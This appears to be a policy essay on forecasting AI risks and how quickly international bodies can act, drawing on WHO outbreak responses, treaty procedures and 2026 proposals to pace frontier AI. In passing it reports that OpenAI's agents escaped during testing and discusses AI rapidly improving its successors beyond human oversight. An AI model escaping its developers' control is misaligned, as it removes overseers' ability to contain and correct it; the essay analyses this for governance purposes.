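The AI Digest's forecasters predicted benchmark results well, but they underestimated how much people would pay for AI. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

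Their record on danger was mixed. They correctly thought that OpenAI would probably raise its risk ratings from low to medium for cybersecurity and for models acting autonomously. But they gave only a 30% chance that it would raise the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. Epoch AI thinks they underestimated how much models could help people without expertise, and notes that another study that year found that biology experts and superforecasters made the same mistake.

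Other forecasters predicted harm that probably did not occur. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of scored forecasts, includes a prediction that 2025 would bring the first AI incident to kill hundreds of people or cause billions in damage. The collection rates this prediction as probably false.

Harm is harder to forecast partly because it depends on several things going wrong, and errors in estimating each one can multiply. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a dangerous capability arrives within two years, a 50% chance that somebody then releases it without good safeguards, and a 30% chance that somebody uses it to do serious damage. The chance of all three is 12%. If each estimate is twice as high as it should be, that 12% is eight times too high. There is also much less data on harm. Benchmarks produce new scores every few weeks, but Xavier notes that systematic data on the frequency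 and severity of AI harms remain limited.

The lag between capability and use can give regulators extra time. The median expert in LEAP forecast that about 7% of American ride-hailing trips would be driverless in 2027. Mayland forecast 2.2% because he gave more weight to manufacturing and to getting permission city by city. Harms that need widespread use, such as large job losses, might be similarly slow to arrive. But a cyberattack needs only one user, so regulators should not count on a delay there.

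In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. The short-term results therefore don't help a regulator choose between experts who think AI could cause human extinction and experts who don't.

### The official foresight bodies

Governments already have several sources of shared foresight on AI. The most established is the International AI Safety Report. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between because a yearly report could not keep up with AI development. The 2026 edition divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. The report reviews evidence, so it is more useful for deciding what to watch than when to act.

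The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030*, which Xavier summarises, sets out scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or speeds up. The OECD did not give the scenarios probabilities, and it found that the evidence could not rule any of them out. A regulator could use them to check that a draft rule would still make sense if progress stalled or sped up, but they would not help it decide when the rule should take effect.

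The UN's scientific panel has published a preliminary report and a separate brief on the escape of OpenAI's agents. The brief explained the escape after it happened, which can prevent another but is not a forecast. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models directly, sometimes before release. They are best placed to find out what the newest models can do, if developers give them access.

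Regulators currently have to rely mostly on private groups, such as the Forecasting Research Institute, for estimates of how likely AI developments are by specific dates. A central body could hire such groups, but so could any national government, and the cost is small. The institute's LEAP panel pays each expert $2,000 a year. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, so regulators could probably buy more careful forecasts.

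#### The Policy Delphi on European AI governance

Some foresight methods are meant to bring out disagreements about policy rather than predict dates. In a traditional Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own until they come closer to agreement. A Policy Delphi is designed to reveal the full range of views and the reasons behind them.

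Ojanen and colleagues ran one on European AI governance in mid-2024 and published the results in December 2025. They invited 203 people, of whom 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve took part in both, so the panel had 29 members. The first round covered risks and gaps in EU rules, and the second asked about specific policies. The first-round participants were five policymakers, eight academics, seven people from think tanks and campaign groups, and two from industry.

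The panel broadly agreed that whether European AI rules stay useful will depend more on how well authorities implement and enforce them than on their technical details or scope. This goes against the EU's usual approach to "future-proof" law, which is to avoid naming particular technologies. The later delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties fits the panel's view. The experts also thought the policies they most wanted, such as more citizen participation, were less likely to happen.

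The study is small. The 18% of the first-round panel who expected extreme risks within two decades were only four people. Ojanen and colleagues also departed from the usual method by letting new experts join in the second round and giving them only general findings from the first. The results are better evidence of what well-informed Europeans were arguing than of how many held each view.

### The cost of being wrong

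Forecasts will often be wrong, so a regulator has to decide which kind of mistake it would rather make. Let *p* be the chance that a danger is real, *C* the loss from a needless rule, and *L* the loss if the danger is real and there is no rule. If the rule would prevent *L*, the regulator should act when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*).

If a missed danger would do nine times as much harm as a needless rule, the regulator should act on any probability above 10%, even when the danger is unlikely. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament had been dangers rather than test scores, a regulator who relied on the superforecasters' average of 9.7% would have waited, while one who relied on the experts' 24.6% would have acted.

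Centralisation changes who suffers from a mistake. Suppose every decision-maker misses 20% of real dangers and restricts 20% of harmless uses. The table compares a central body with ten regimes whose mistakes are independent.

| Situation (illustrative) | Central body | Ten separate regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Real danger that each country can stop at home | 20% chance that all ten are exposed | Two of the ten exposed on average |
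| Real danger that all ten must act to stop | 20% chance that all ten are exposed | 89% chance that all ten are exposed |
| Harmless use | 20% chance of a restriction in all ten | Restriction in two of the ten on average |

For harmless uses, the average burden is the same under central and separate regimes, but separate regimes can correct their mistakes more easily. If two countries ban a harmless medical chatbot and eight allow it, the two can see that it does no harm in the others. A central ban would leave no such comparison, so the mistake might last longer. Separate regimes can also correct mistakes about dangers that each country can handle at home, because countries that overlook a danger can learn from those that notice it.

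Separate regimes do far worse than a central body against a danger that everyone must act to stop, because a mistake by any one regime exposes all the others. If ten regimes each have an independent 80% chance of getting it right, the chance that all ten do is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

Separate regimes have these advantages only if they make different mistakes. If all ten rely on the same forecast and interpret it the same way, they will be right or wrong together, as they would be under a central body. Shared foresight lets every government start early, but it can also lead them all to restrict the same harmless use or overlook the same danger.

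A central body might make fewer mistakes if it combined many forecasts, since the tournament's median forecast did much better than individual members' forecasts. However, combining forecasts cannot remove an error that nearly everyone makes, such as underestimating AI in 2022.

A needless rule is also easier to undo than a failure to catch a dangerous system, which may cause irreversible harm. The rule can expire, although the companies it hurt may not recover, and the institution may lose credibility, as the World Health Organization did with some politicians after the 2009 flu pandemic. It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether a regulator made a mistake, because a warning that leads to a good rule may prevent the harm and then look like a false alarm.

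### Rules that wait for a measurement

Conditional rules for AI can protect people without anyone having to predict when a danger will arise. Governments agree in advance that if a model passes a certain test, its developer must, for example, restrict access to it or submit it to independent review. Xavier recommends such "if-then" rules where uncertainty is high, and suggests that incidents and signs of misuse could also trigger them.

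A false alarm does much less harm under these rules. If the dangerous capability never appears, developers lose only the time they spend on testing. The rules may also be easier to agree on. Someone who expects a capability in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2050 can support the same rule, because the second person thinks the rule will affect nobody for decades.

Suppose regulators had decided that models able to do three-hour tasks needed extra safeguards. Based on the experts' forecasts, they might have set the rule to start at the end of 2026. If the rule had instead taken effect when a model reached three hours on METR's measure, it would have applied on 8 May, more than seven months earlier, even though the forecast was wrong.

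But the same measurements show a weakness in conditional rules. If the regulators had set the trigger at two hours, to leave time to prepare before any model reached three, they would have gained no extra time, because a single model raised the figure from 1.5 hours to more than three. Conditional rules help only if the measurement comes far enough before the harm for somebody to respond, or if the response can start at once.

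Sometimes harm may come before the test result, as when OpenAI's agents escaped during testing. A rule that applied only after a model had failed a test would have come too late, so developers of advanced systems would need to test them under secure conditions.

Regulators also need a reliable test. A rule triggered by a score of 90% on the original Tier 4 might never have applied, even to a perfect model, because the problems contained errors. Tying rules to the computing power used in training avoids that problem, but Xavier notes that models have recently improved a lot through changes made after the main training and through using more computation when they answer. A model could therefore become dangerous without crossing the threshold.

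A rule also should not depend on a scale that the developer controls, because the developer could drop the scale and leave the rule without a trigger. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion in 2025, but could not score the answers because OpenAI dropped the category that April.

Someone still has to predict which capability leads to which harm, even if nobody has to predict the date. This is easiest for dangers such as AI helping someone make a virus, because experts can design a test of the steps involved. Harms that build up gradually across many models and companies are much harder to predict. More members of the European Delphi panel were worried about the concentration of power than about any other risk to democratic societies, and no test of a single model would show when that had gone too far.

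## Whether warnings become decisions, and which rules speed them up

A forecast or a test result has no effect until somebody with authority acts on it. In 2014 the World Health Organization (WHO) had an early warning about Ebola in West Africa, experts in the field, and an official with the legal power to declare an emergency, but it still took four and a half months to declare one.

### Ebola in 2014

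The WHO's African office published its first report on the outbreak in Guinea on 23 March. An international team left for Guinea five days later, and on 8 April officials told reporters in Geneva that this was one of the most challenging Ebola outbreaks they had faced (WHO, 2015). Recognition, one of the three stages that *Evaluating crisis response speed of international organisations* times separately, had therefore taken about two weeks.

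Deciding took much longer, partly because the outbreak seemed to ease. On 19 May Guinea's health minister told the WHO's annual assembly that field investigations were "yielding very encouraging results". Sierra Leone reported its first cases later that month. On 27 June a network of outbreak specialists urged the WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, to lead the response more forcefully, and she raised the organisation's internal alert to its highest level. An airline passenger carried the virus to Lagos on 20 July. An emergency committee then met by teleconference on 6 and 7 August, according to a WHO statement, and Chan made the legal declaration of an international emergency on 8 August, four months after the Geneva press conference.

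Implementation was slow too. The American and British governments announced plans for treatment centres in Liberia and Sierra Leone on 8 September. Grunewald, Leon and Greenwood (2017) report that the US military's hospitals opened only after the epidemic had peaked. By February 2016 there had been more than 28,000 cases and 11,000 deaths (Busby, Grépin and Youde, *Ebola*, 2016).

As the WHO points out, its response began long before the declaration, and it had sent 112 experts to the region by 5 May, so four months overstates how long it did nothing. But Chan said in July that the WHO could not meet the needs alone, and the declaration was its main way of alerting everyone else. The ODI, a research institute in London, calls the response "criminally late" and says agencies on the ground had given enough warning.

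On 23 September, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned of up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by 2015. IESE Business School says the world took notice only then, but the US and Britain had already made their announcements, and the UN had set up an emergency mission five days earlier. The forecast may still have helped to keep money and staff coming. It was about fifty times the final number of cases, but it assumed no further action, and by then the response was starting to grow substantially.

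### What the assessment panel blamed

In March 2015 the WHO appointed a group of outside experts, the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, to find out what had gone wrong in its response to the outbreak. The panel found that experienced staff had sent messages about how serious the outbreak was, but that either the messages did not reach senior leaders or the leaders did not recognise their significance.

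The delay had many causes. Earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small (the largest had 425 cases), so anyone extrapolating from them would have expected this one to end soon. Some governments at first denied that they had cases. WHO officials were reluctant to challenge their own members and worried about the economic damage a declaration would do. They also remembered being criticised for declaring an emergency over the 2009 flu. This last cause supports the suspicion that criticising a central body for overreacting makes it slower the next time, although the panel lists it as only one of several.

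More than 40 governments also restricted travel or trade with countries that reported cases, going beyond what the WHO had recommended. This gave the next country with an outbreak a reason not to report it. An AI developer might likewise hesitate to report an escaped system if it expected foreign governments to quickly ban its products.

The most troubling finding for supporters of foresight is that the WHO's members were told in 2011 how to prepare for the next emergency, but had not created the recommended contingency fund when Ebola arrived. A review committee had called for a fund of at least $100 million after the flu pandemic, along with a reserve workforce and other measures. The members agreed to create the fund in May 2015, and the panel then asked them to put $100 million into it. They had also failed to carry out duties they had already accepted. By November 2014 only 64 countries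 had told the WHO that they had the disease surveillance and response capacities that its binding regulations require. The panel thought the outbreak "might have looked very different" if governments had put the same will and money into the regulations over the previous five years.

#### An alarm with only one setting

The panel also criticised the regulations for giving Chan only two options, declaring a full international emergency or declaring nothing, and recommended an intermediate level of alert.

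If a needless declaration does a quarter as much harm as a missed epidemic, an official following the rule for weighing the two mistakes should declare an emergency when its probability is above 20%. A milder alert that does a tenth as much harm as a declaration when it is needless, and prevents half the loss from an epidemic when it is not, is worth issuing at any probability above about 5%. An AI body that could only ban a model or leave it alone would face the same all-or-nothing choice as Chan, and would probably wait too long for the same reason.

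#### How long a new agency takes

Some people wanted a new agency for health emergencies, but the panel preferred to reform the WHO, since a new agency would have depended on it for expertise. The panel estimated that founding a new agency would take one to two years, based on the experience of UNAIDS, UN Women, the Global Fund and the vaccine alliance Gavi. That is much faster than the median of 4.9 years for the bodies and agreements compared earlier, mainly because none of the four had to wait for dozens of parliaments to ratify a treaty. The UN's scientific panel on AI took about 17 months, which is within the same range. But all of these bodies provide money, advice or evidence, and none can order a government or company to stop doing something.

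### Zika and the same director-general

The WHO moved faster on Zika, a mosquito-borne virus. Brazil declared a national emergency on 11 November 2015 over a rise in babies born with unusually small heads. Chan declared an international emergency on 1 February 2016, 82 days later, compared with 138 days for Ebola. Scientists had not yet proved that Zika caused the birth defects, so she acted on weaker evidence than she'd had in 2014.

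The comparison depends on the starting date. Brazil confirmed in May 2015 that Zika was circulating, and the WHO declared an emergency almost nine months later. But Zika is usually mild in adults, and in May nobody had reason to expect an emergency.

The organisation, its regulations and its director-general were the same in both cases, so centralisation cannot explain the difference. The criticism over Ebola probably made the WHO readier to act. Its job was also easier, because Brazil had already announced its own emergency and the WHO did not have to contradict a government that was downplaying the problem. Koenig's *The Art of Collective Response in Global Health Governance* compares SARS in 2003 with Ebola in 2014. Both qualified for the same phase of the WHO's pandemic scale, but governments contained SARS after about 700 deaths.

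### Voting rules and the output of thirty organisations

A team of political scientists counted the decisions that governments took in 30 international organisations, half global and half regional, between 1980 and 2011. They then checked whether the number of decisions varied with the way each organisation made them.

One feature they measured is pooling, in which states give up their individual vetoes, usually by accepting majority votes. Suppose ten governments each independently have a 90% chance of supporting a proposal. All ten will support it only about 35% of the time, but at least seven will do so almost 99% of the time. In 2004, about 35% of 266 international organisations still decided by unanimity or consensus.

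The other main feature is delegation, in which states give an independent international body the authority to act or to set the agenda. One would expect both features to help. Because some organisations take hundreds of decisions a year and others a dozen, the team compared each organisation with its own past. Their short-term index compares a year's output with that of the previous three years, and their long-term index compares it with that of all earlier years. A short-term score of 1 means no change.

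| Change in the organisation | Associated change in output |
|---|---|
| Pooling rises from the first to the third quartile | Long-term index up by 0.14 |
| Delegation rises from the first to the third quartile | Short-term index down from 1.14 to 1.02 |
| More organisations active in the same region | Higher long-term output |

The Lisbon Treaty extended majority voting in the European Union in 2009. The model predicted that the EU's long-term index would rise by 0.05, and it rose by 0.04 from 2010 to 2011, or about 120 more decisions a year. For the International Whaling Commission, the change in delegation would have reduced the number of resolutions in 1991 from six to four.

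The delegation result poses a problem for the foresight argument. A central office that could put its own proposals on governments' agenda would have agenda-setting power, one of the kinds of delegation associated with lower output. The team attributes this to the time governments spend supervising a body that may have aims of its own. They counted only decisions taken by governments, so an office that settled matters by itself could make its organisation look less productive. They tested for this and doubt that it explains the result. Delegation did less harm to output, and sometimes helped, where campaign groups, companies and scientists had a lot of access to the organisation.

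The evidence here is fairly favourable to fragmentation. Organisations with more neighbours in the same region increased their output over the long term, perhaps because competition kept them active.

None of this measures speed directly. A council that adopts twelve decisions a year may spend a month on each, or may have seventy-two proposals in progress and spend six years on each. Counting decisions also gives a routine budget decision the same weight as a new treaty. The link between pooling and long-term output stops being statistically significant if the analysis does not adjust for events that affected every organisation in a given year, or for fixed differences between organisations. Governments that already agree may find it easier to give up their vetoes, in which case agreement would explain both the voting rule and the output.

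*When are international organizations responsive to policy problems?* (2023) examines how eight organisations responded to armed conflicts between 1980 and 2015, and finds that their responses depended more on the severity of the conflict than on differences in power between states. But governments see that severity only once people are dying, so the finding gives little reason to expect organisations to respond to a forecast.

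### Informal relations and peace operations

For her book *Time to react*, Heidi Hardt collected response times for 61 peace operations by four regional organisations between 1991 and 2009, and interviewed 50 ambassadors. She measured the time from a government's or the UN's request for help to the start of the operation on the ground. A review of the book in The Global Observatory reports averages of 3.8 months for the African Union and 6 months for the EU. The African Union was faster even though the EU had far more money and soldiers.

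Hardt's explanation is that the African Union's ambassadors knew and trusted each other, and settled their differences in corridors and over dinner. EU ambassadors had more formal meetings and less opportunity to talk frankly. In another of her cases, Serbia threatened to block a European security mission in Kosovo in 2008. Serbia's ambassador had become friends with other women ambassadors at a regular lunch, and she persuaded her government to let the mission continue.

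The Global Observatory is right to be cautious about the averages. A dozen civilian advisers are easier to approve than a battalion, and Hardt does not adjust for the kind of operation. Arriving early would also help little if the soldiers were too poorly equipped to do the job. The rules may also explain the difference in speed. Since 2004 the African Union's Peace and Security Council has had only fifteen members, who can decide by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus. The EU committee includes every member government, and the EU generally needs unanimity to launch an operation.

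Even so, both are central bodies in their regions, and one took over 50% longer than the other. If personal trust is part of the reason, a new AI body would be slowest in its first years, when its members had only just met.

### Four procedures that save time

Some international bodies have rules that let them skip the slowest steps of making a treaty.

#### Adjusting the Montreal Protocol

Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol on ozone quickly. Formal talks began in December 1986, governments signed the text in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. But the signing came 13 years after the first warning, in 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, nine years before the treaty.

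The protocol's later speed came from a procedure called adjustment. Expert panels review the science and technology at least every four years. Any party can then propose tighter limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the secretariat circulates the proposal six months before a meeting. The parties try to reach consensus but can vote if they fail. The new limits bind every party six months after official notice of the decision, including any that voted against them, and no parliament has to ratify them.

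In London on 29 June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol replaced a planned 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. This adjustment did not need ratification and took effect on 7 March 1991. At the same meeting, the parties added more chemicals to the treaty through an amendment, which did need ratification. It took effect on 10 August 1992, seventeen months after the adjustment. The same governments agreed to both changes on the same day, so the gap is unusually clear evidence that a procedure can save time.

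The protocol is also the best working example of what Cihon and colleagues hoped for, because it links regular expert assessment to the power to make decisions. It is weakest at handling new dangers, as the delay over hydrofluorocarbons showed.

#### Tacit acceptance in shipping

Amendments to the main treaty on safety at sea once needed explicit acceptance by two-thirds of its parties. Governments adopted several sets of amendments to the 1960 version, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force. Under the 1974 version, amendments to the technical rules take effect by default. When governments adopt one, they set a period of at least a year for objections. The amendment takes effect six months after that period ends, unless more than a third of the parties object or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. If it takes effect, countries that objected can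 still opt out of it.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure for a security code covering ships and ports. They adopted the code on 12 December 2002, and it took effect about 18½ months later, on 1 July 2004. The binding code for autonomous ships is due to be adopted by July 2030 under the same procedure and to take effect in January 2032.

#### Resolution 1373

The Security Council responded to the same attacks in seventeen days. On 28 September 2001 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1373, which required every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, and its decisions under that chapter bind all UN members at once. A resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States.

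The drafters took much of the text from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing, which only four countries had ratified by the day of the attacks. As with the nuclear accident treaty after Chernobyl, somebody had written the rules before a shock made governments want them.

Carrying out the resolution took longer, because countries still had to pass laws and train bank regulators. It took until 2003 for every member to send the Council a first report. The resolution also left "terrorism" undefined, which let some governments use their new laws against political opponents. A hurried resolution on "dangerous AI" could leave that term undefined too.

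#### One official

Under the WHO's regulations, a country must report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The director-general consults that country and asks a committee of experts for advice, but alone decides whether to declare an emergency. The committee is partly a check on that power. The WHO added it in 2005, after travel advice that the director-general had issued alone during the SARS outbreak did serious economic damage.

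On 21 July 2022 the World Health Organization's emergency committee on mpox split nine to six against declaring an emergency. Two days later the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one, eleven weeks after Britain had reported its first case of the year. If the rules had required a majority of the committee, the declaration would have come later.

However, how well the power works depends on the person who holds it, as the response to Ebola showed under nearly the same rules. *Time frames* (Eijking, 2026) describes another drawback. Organisations that build rapid response systems come to rely on standard procedures, large uniform datasets and experts they already employ. This helps them react faster but gives outsiders less opportunity to say that the experts are overconfident.

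#### What the procedures have in common

| Procedure | Case | Adoption to legal effect | Who can stop it or stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | CFC phase-out, June 1990 | 8 months | Enough parties to defeat a vote; nobody can stay out afterwards |
| Tacit acceptance | Ship and port security, December 2002 | 18½ months | A large bloc can stop it; any state can stay out |
| Security Council resolution | Terrorist financing, September 2001 | None | Any permanent member, or seven of the fifteen members |
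| Declaration by one official | Mpox, July 2022 | None | Nobody can stop it, but states can ignore the advice |

All four rules work because states agreed beforehand to a treaty that allows them. They shorten the time an existing body takes to act, but not the time it takes to set one up. Two of the four take effect at once, but both have limits. The Security Council needs the major powers to agree before it can impose duties, and the WHO's director-general can act without their agreement but can only make recommendations.

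### What the United States and China might accept

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a round due in November (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could speed up recognition of a danger, since one government can warn the other within hours, but neither has to act on a warning. Their leaders also seem to disagree about the danger. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under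 human control.

A binding Security Council resolution is probably the easiest of the four for them to accept, because each has a veto. It also requires no new institution. But it is the least useful for acting early, because the Council would have to agree before the harm occurred, and its quickest lawmaking came after an attack had killed almost 3,000 people.

Tacit acceptance may appeal to states because they can always object, and both countries already accept it for ships. But the United States has recently become more suspicious of rules that take effect by default. In July 2025 it rejected amendments to the WHO's health regulations that would otherwise have bound it automatically, and in January 2026 it left the WHO. When governments met in October 2025 to adopt the shipping emissions plan, American delegates pressed for explicit acceptance instead. Tacit acceptance may also be too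 slow for AI. It takes at least eighteen months, longer than the fourteen months in which the best score on FrontierMath's hardest problems rose from about 5% to 97.6%.

Adjustment would be faster, but a state that lost the vote would be bound anyway. The Montreal Protocol originally dealt with this by requiring the majority to account for at least half of the parties' consumption of the chemicals it controlled, which gave large users more influence. An AI treaty could count computing power the same way. The United States and China might then accept adjustments to a number, such as the size of training run that developers must report, as long as the treaty fixed what the number was for. It's much harder to imagine either country letting others vote on whether its companies may train a model.

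Appointing an official who could halt training in both countries seems unachievable for now. The countries would give up less by appointing one who could only raise a graded alarm, and this would at least make a warning harder to suppress.

### Slowing the technology instead

If institutions cannot be made fast enough, another option is to give them more time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compares the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

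Amodei (2026) outlined American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. He argues that pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to proceed safely. He proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block the training or release of models that became more capable without becoming safer (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

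The waiting period is meant to address the danger that AI systems could soon improve their successors so quickly that people can't keep up with the changes. How much time it would add depends on how fast developers already build each generation of models. In the table, each generation takes either six months or one month to build, and developers make no progress during the wait.

| Time that two years of progress would take, in months (illustrative) | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
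|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months per generation | 24 | 26 | 32 | 36 |
| One month per generation | 24 | 35 | 72 | 96 |

If each generation of AI took six months, the proposal would give institutions 8 to 12 more months, too few for the existing central body in the illustrative model, which needs two years to decide. If each generation took one month, it would give them four to six more years, about the median time to found an international body. So the wait adds the most time when AI is speeding up its own development, which is when institutions would have the least chance of keeping up. Both estimates are generous, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

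A slowdown also doesn't require forecasting which danger will arrive first. Like a shared warning, it helps fragmented regimes as much as a central one.

#### Who would impose it

A compulsory slowdown is itself a decision that slow institutions have to make. Amodei first called for one on 12 September, and other AI leaders quickly backed him. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after his first essay. On the day of his second essay, the heads of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British proposal for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

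Companies can slow down without a law, but they slow down less than they would with one. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to build its successors. The 14-day wait is at most a quarter of what Amodei wants the law to require. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) describes this as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. It would be expected if each developer would accept a longer wait only when its rivals had to wait too.

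#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders are shaping the rules to suit themselves. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that it creates "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and does not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he had already suggested in September that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off new demands for regulation, was "orchestrated".

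The argument about fixed costs is reasonable for risk assessments and audits. The cost of an outside audit would burden a company with thirty employees far more than it would Anthropic. Lawmakers could reduce much of this burden by exempting smaller models, although VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about those too, especially ones anybody can download and alter.

The objection is weaker against the waiting period, which applies to whichever company has just built the strongest model and gives its competitors a couple of months to catch up. The wait would not affect a small firm that adapts a model to process invoices, because the firm is not using it to build the next frontier system. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that obeying AI legislation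 should not protect a company from being sued. A company seeking protection might be expected to oppose both positions.

Amodei's motives matter less if somebody else sets the pace. After the first essay, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. But Karpf thinks regulation can change where the technology goes. A waiting period written by Congress and enforced by government inspectors, rather than by the companies themselves, would answer much of this concern.

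Competition with China is a harder problem for the proposal. Amodei says democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and he wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If a new generation of models arrives every six months, a 60-day wait for each would delay American developers by eight months over two years. If their lead is shorter than that, they would lose it unless China accepted a similar wait or chip controls slowed Chinese developers by as much.
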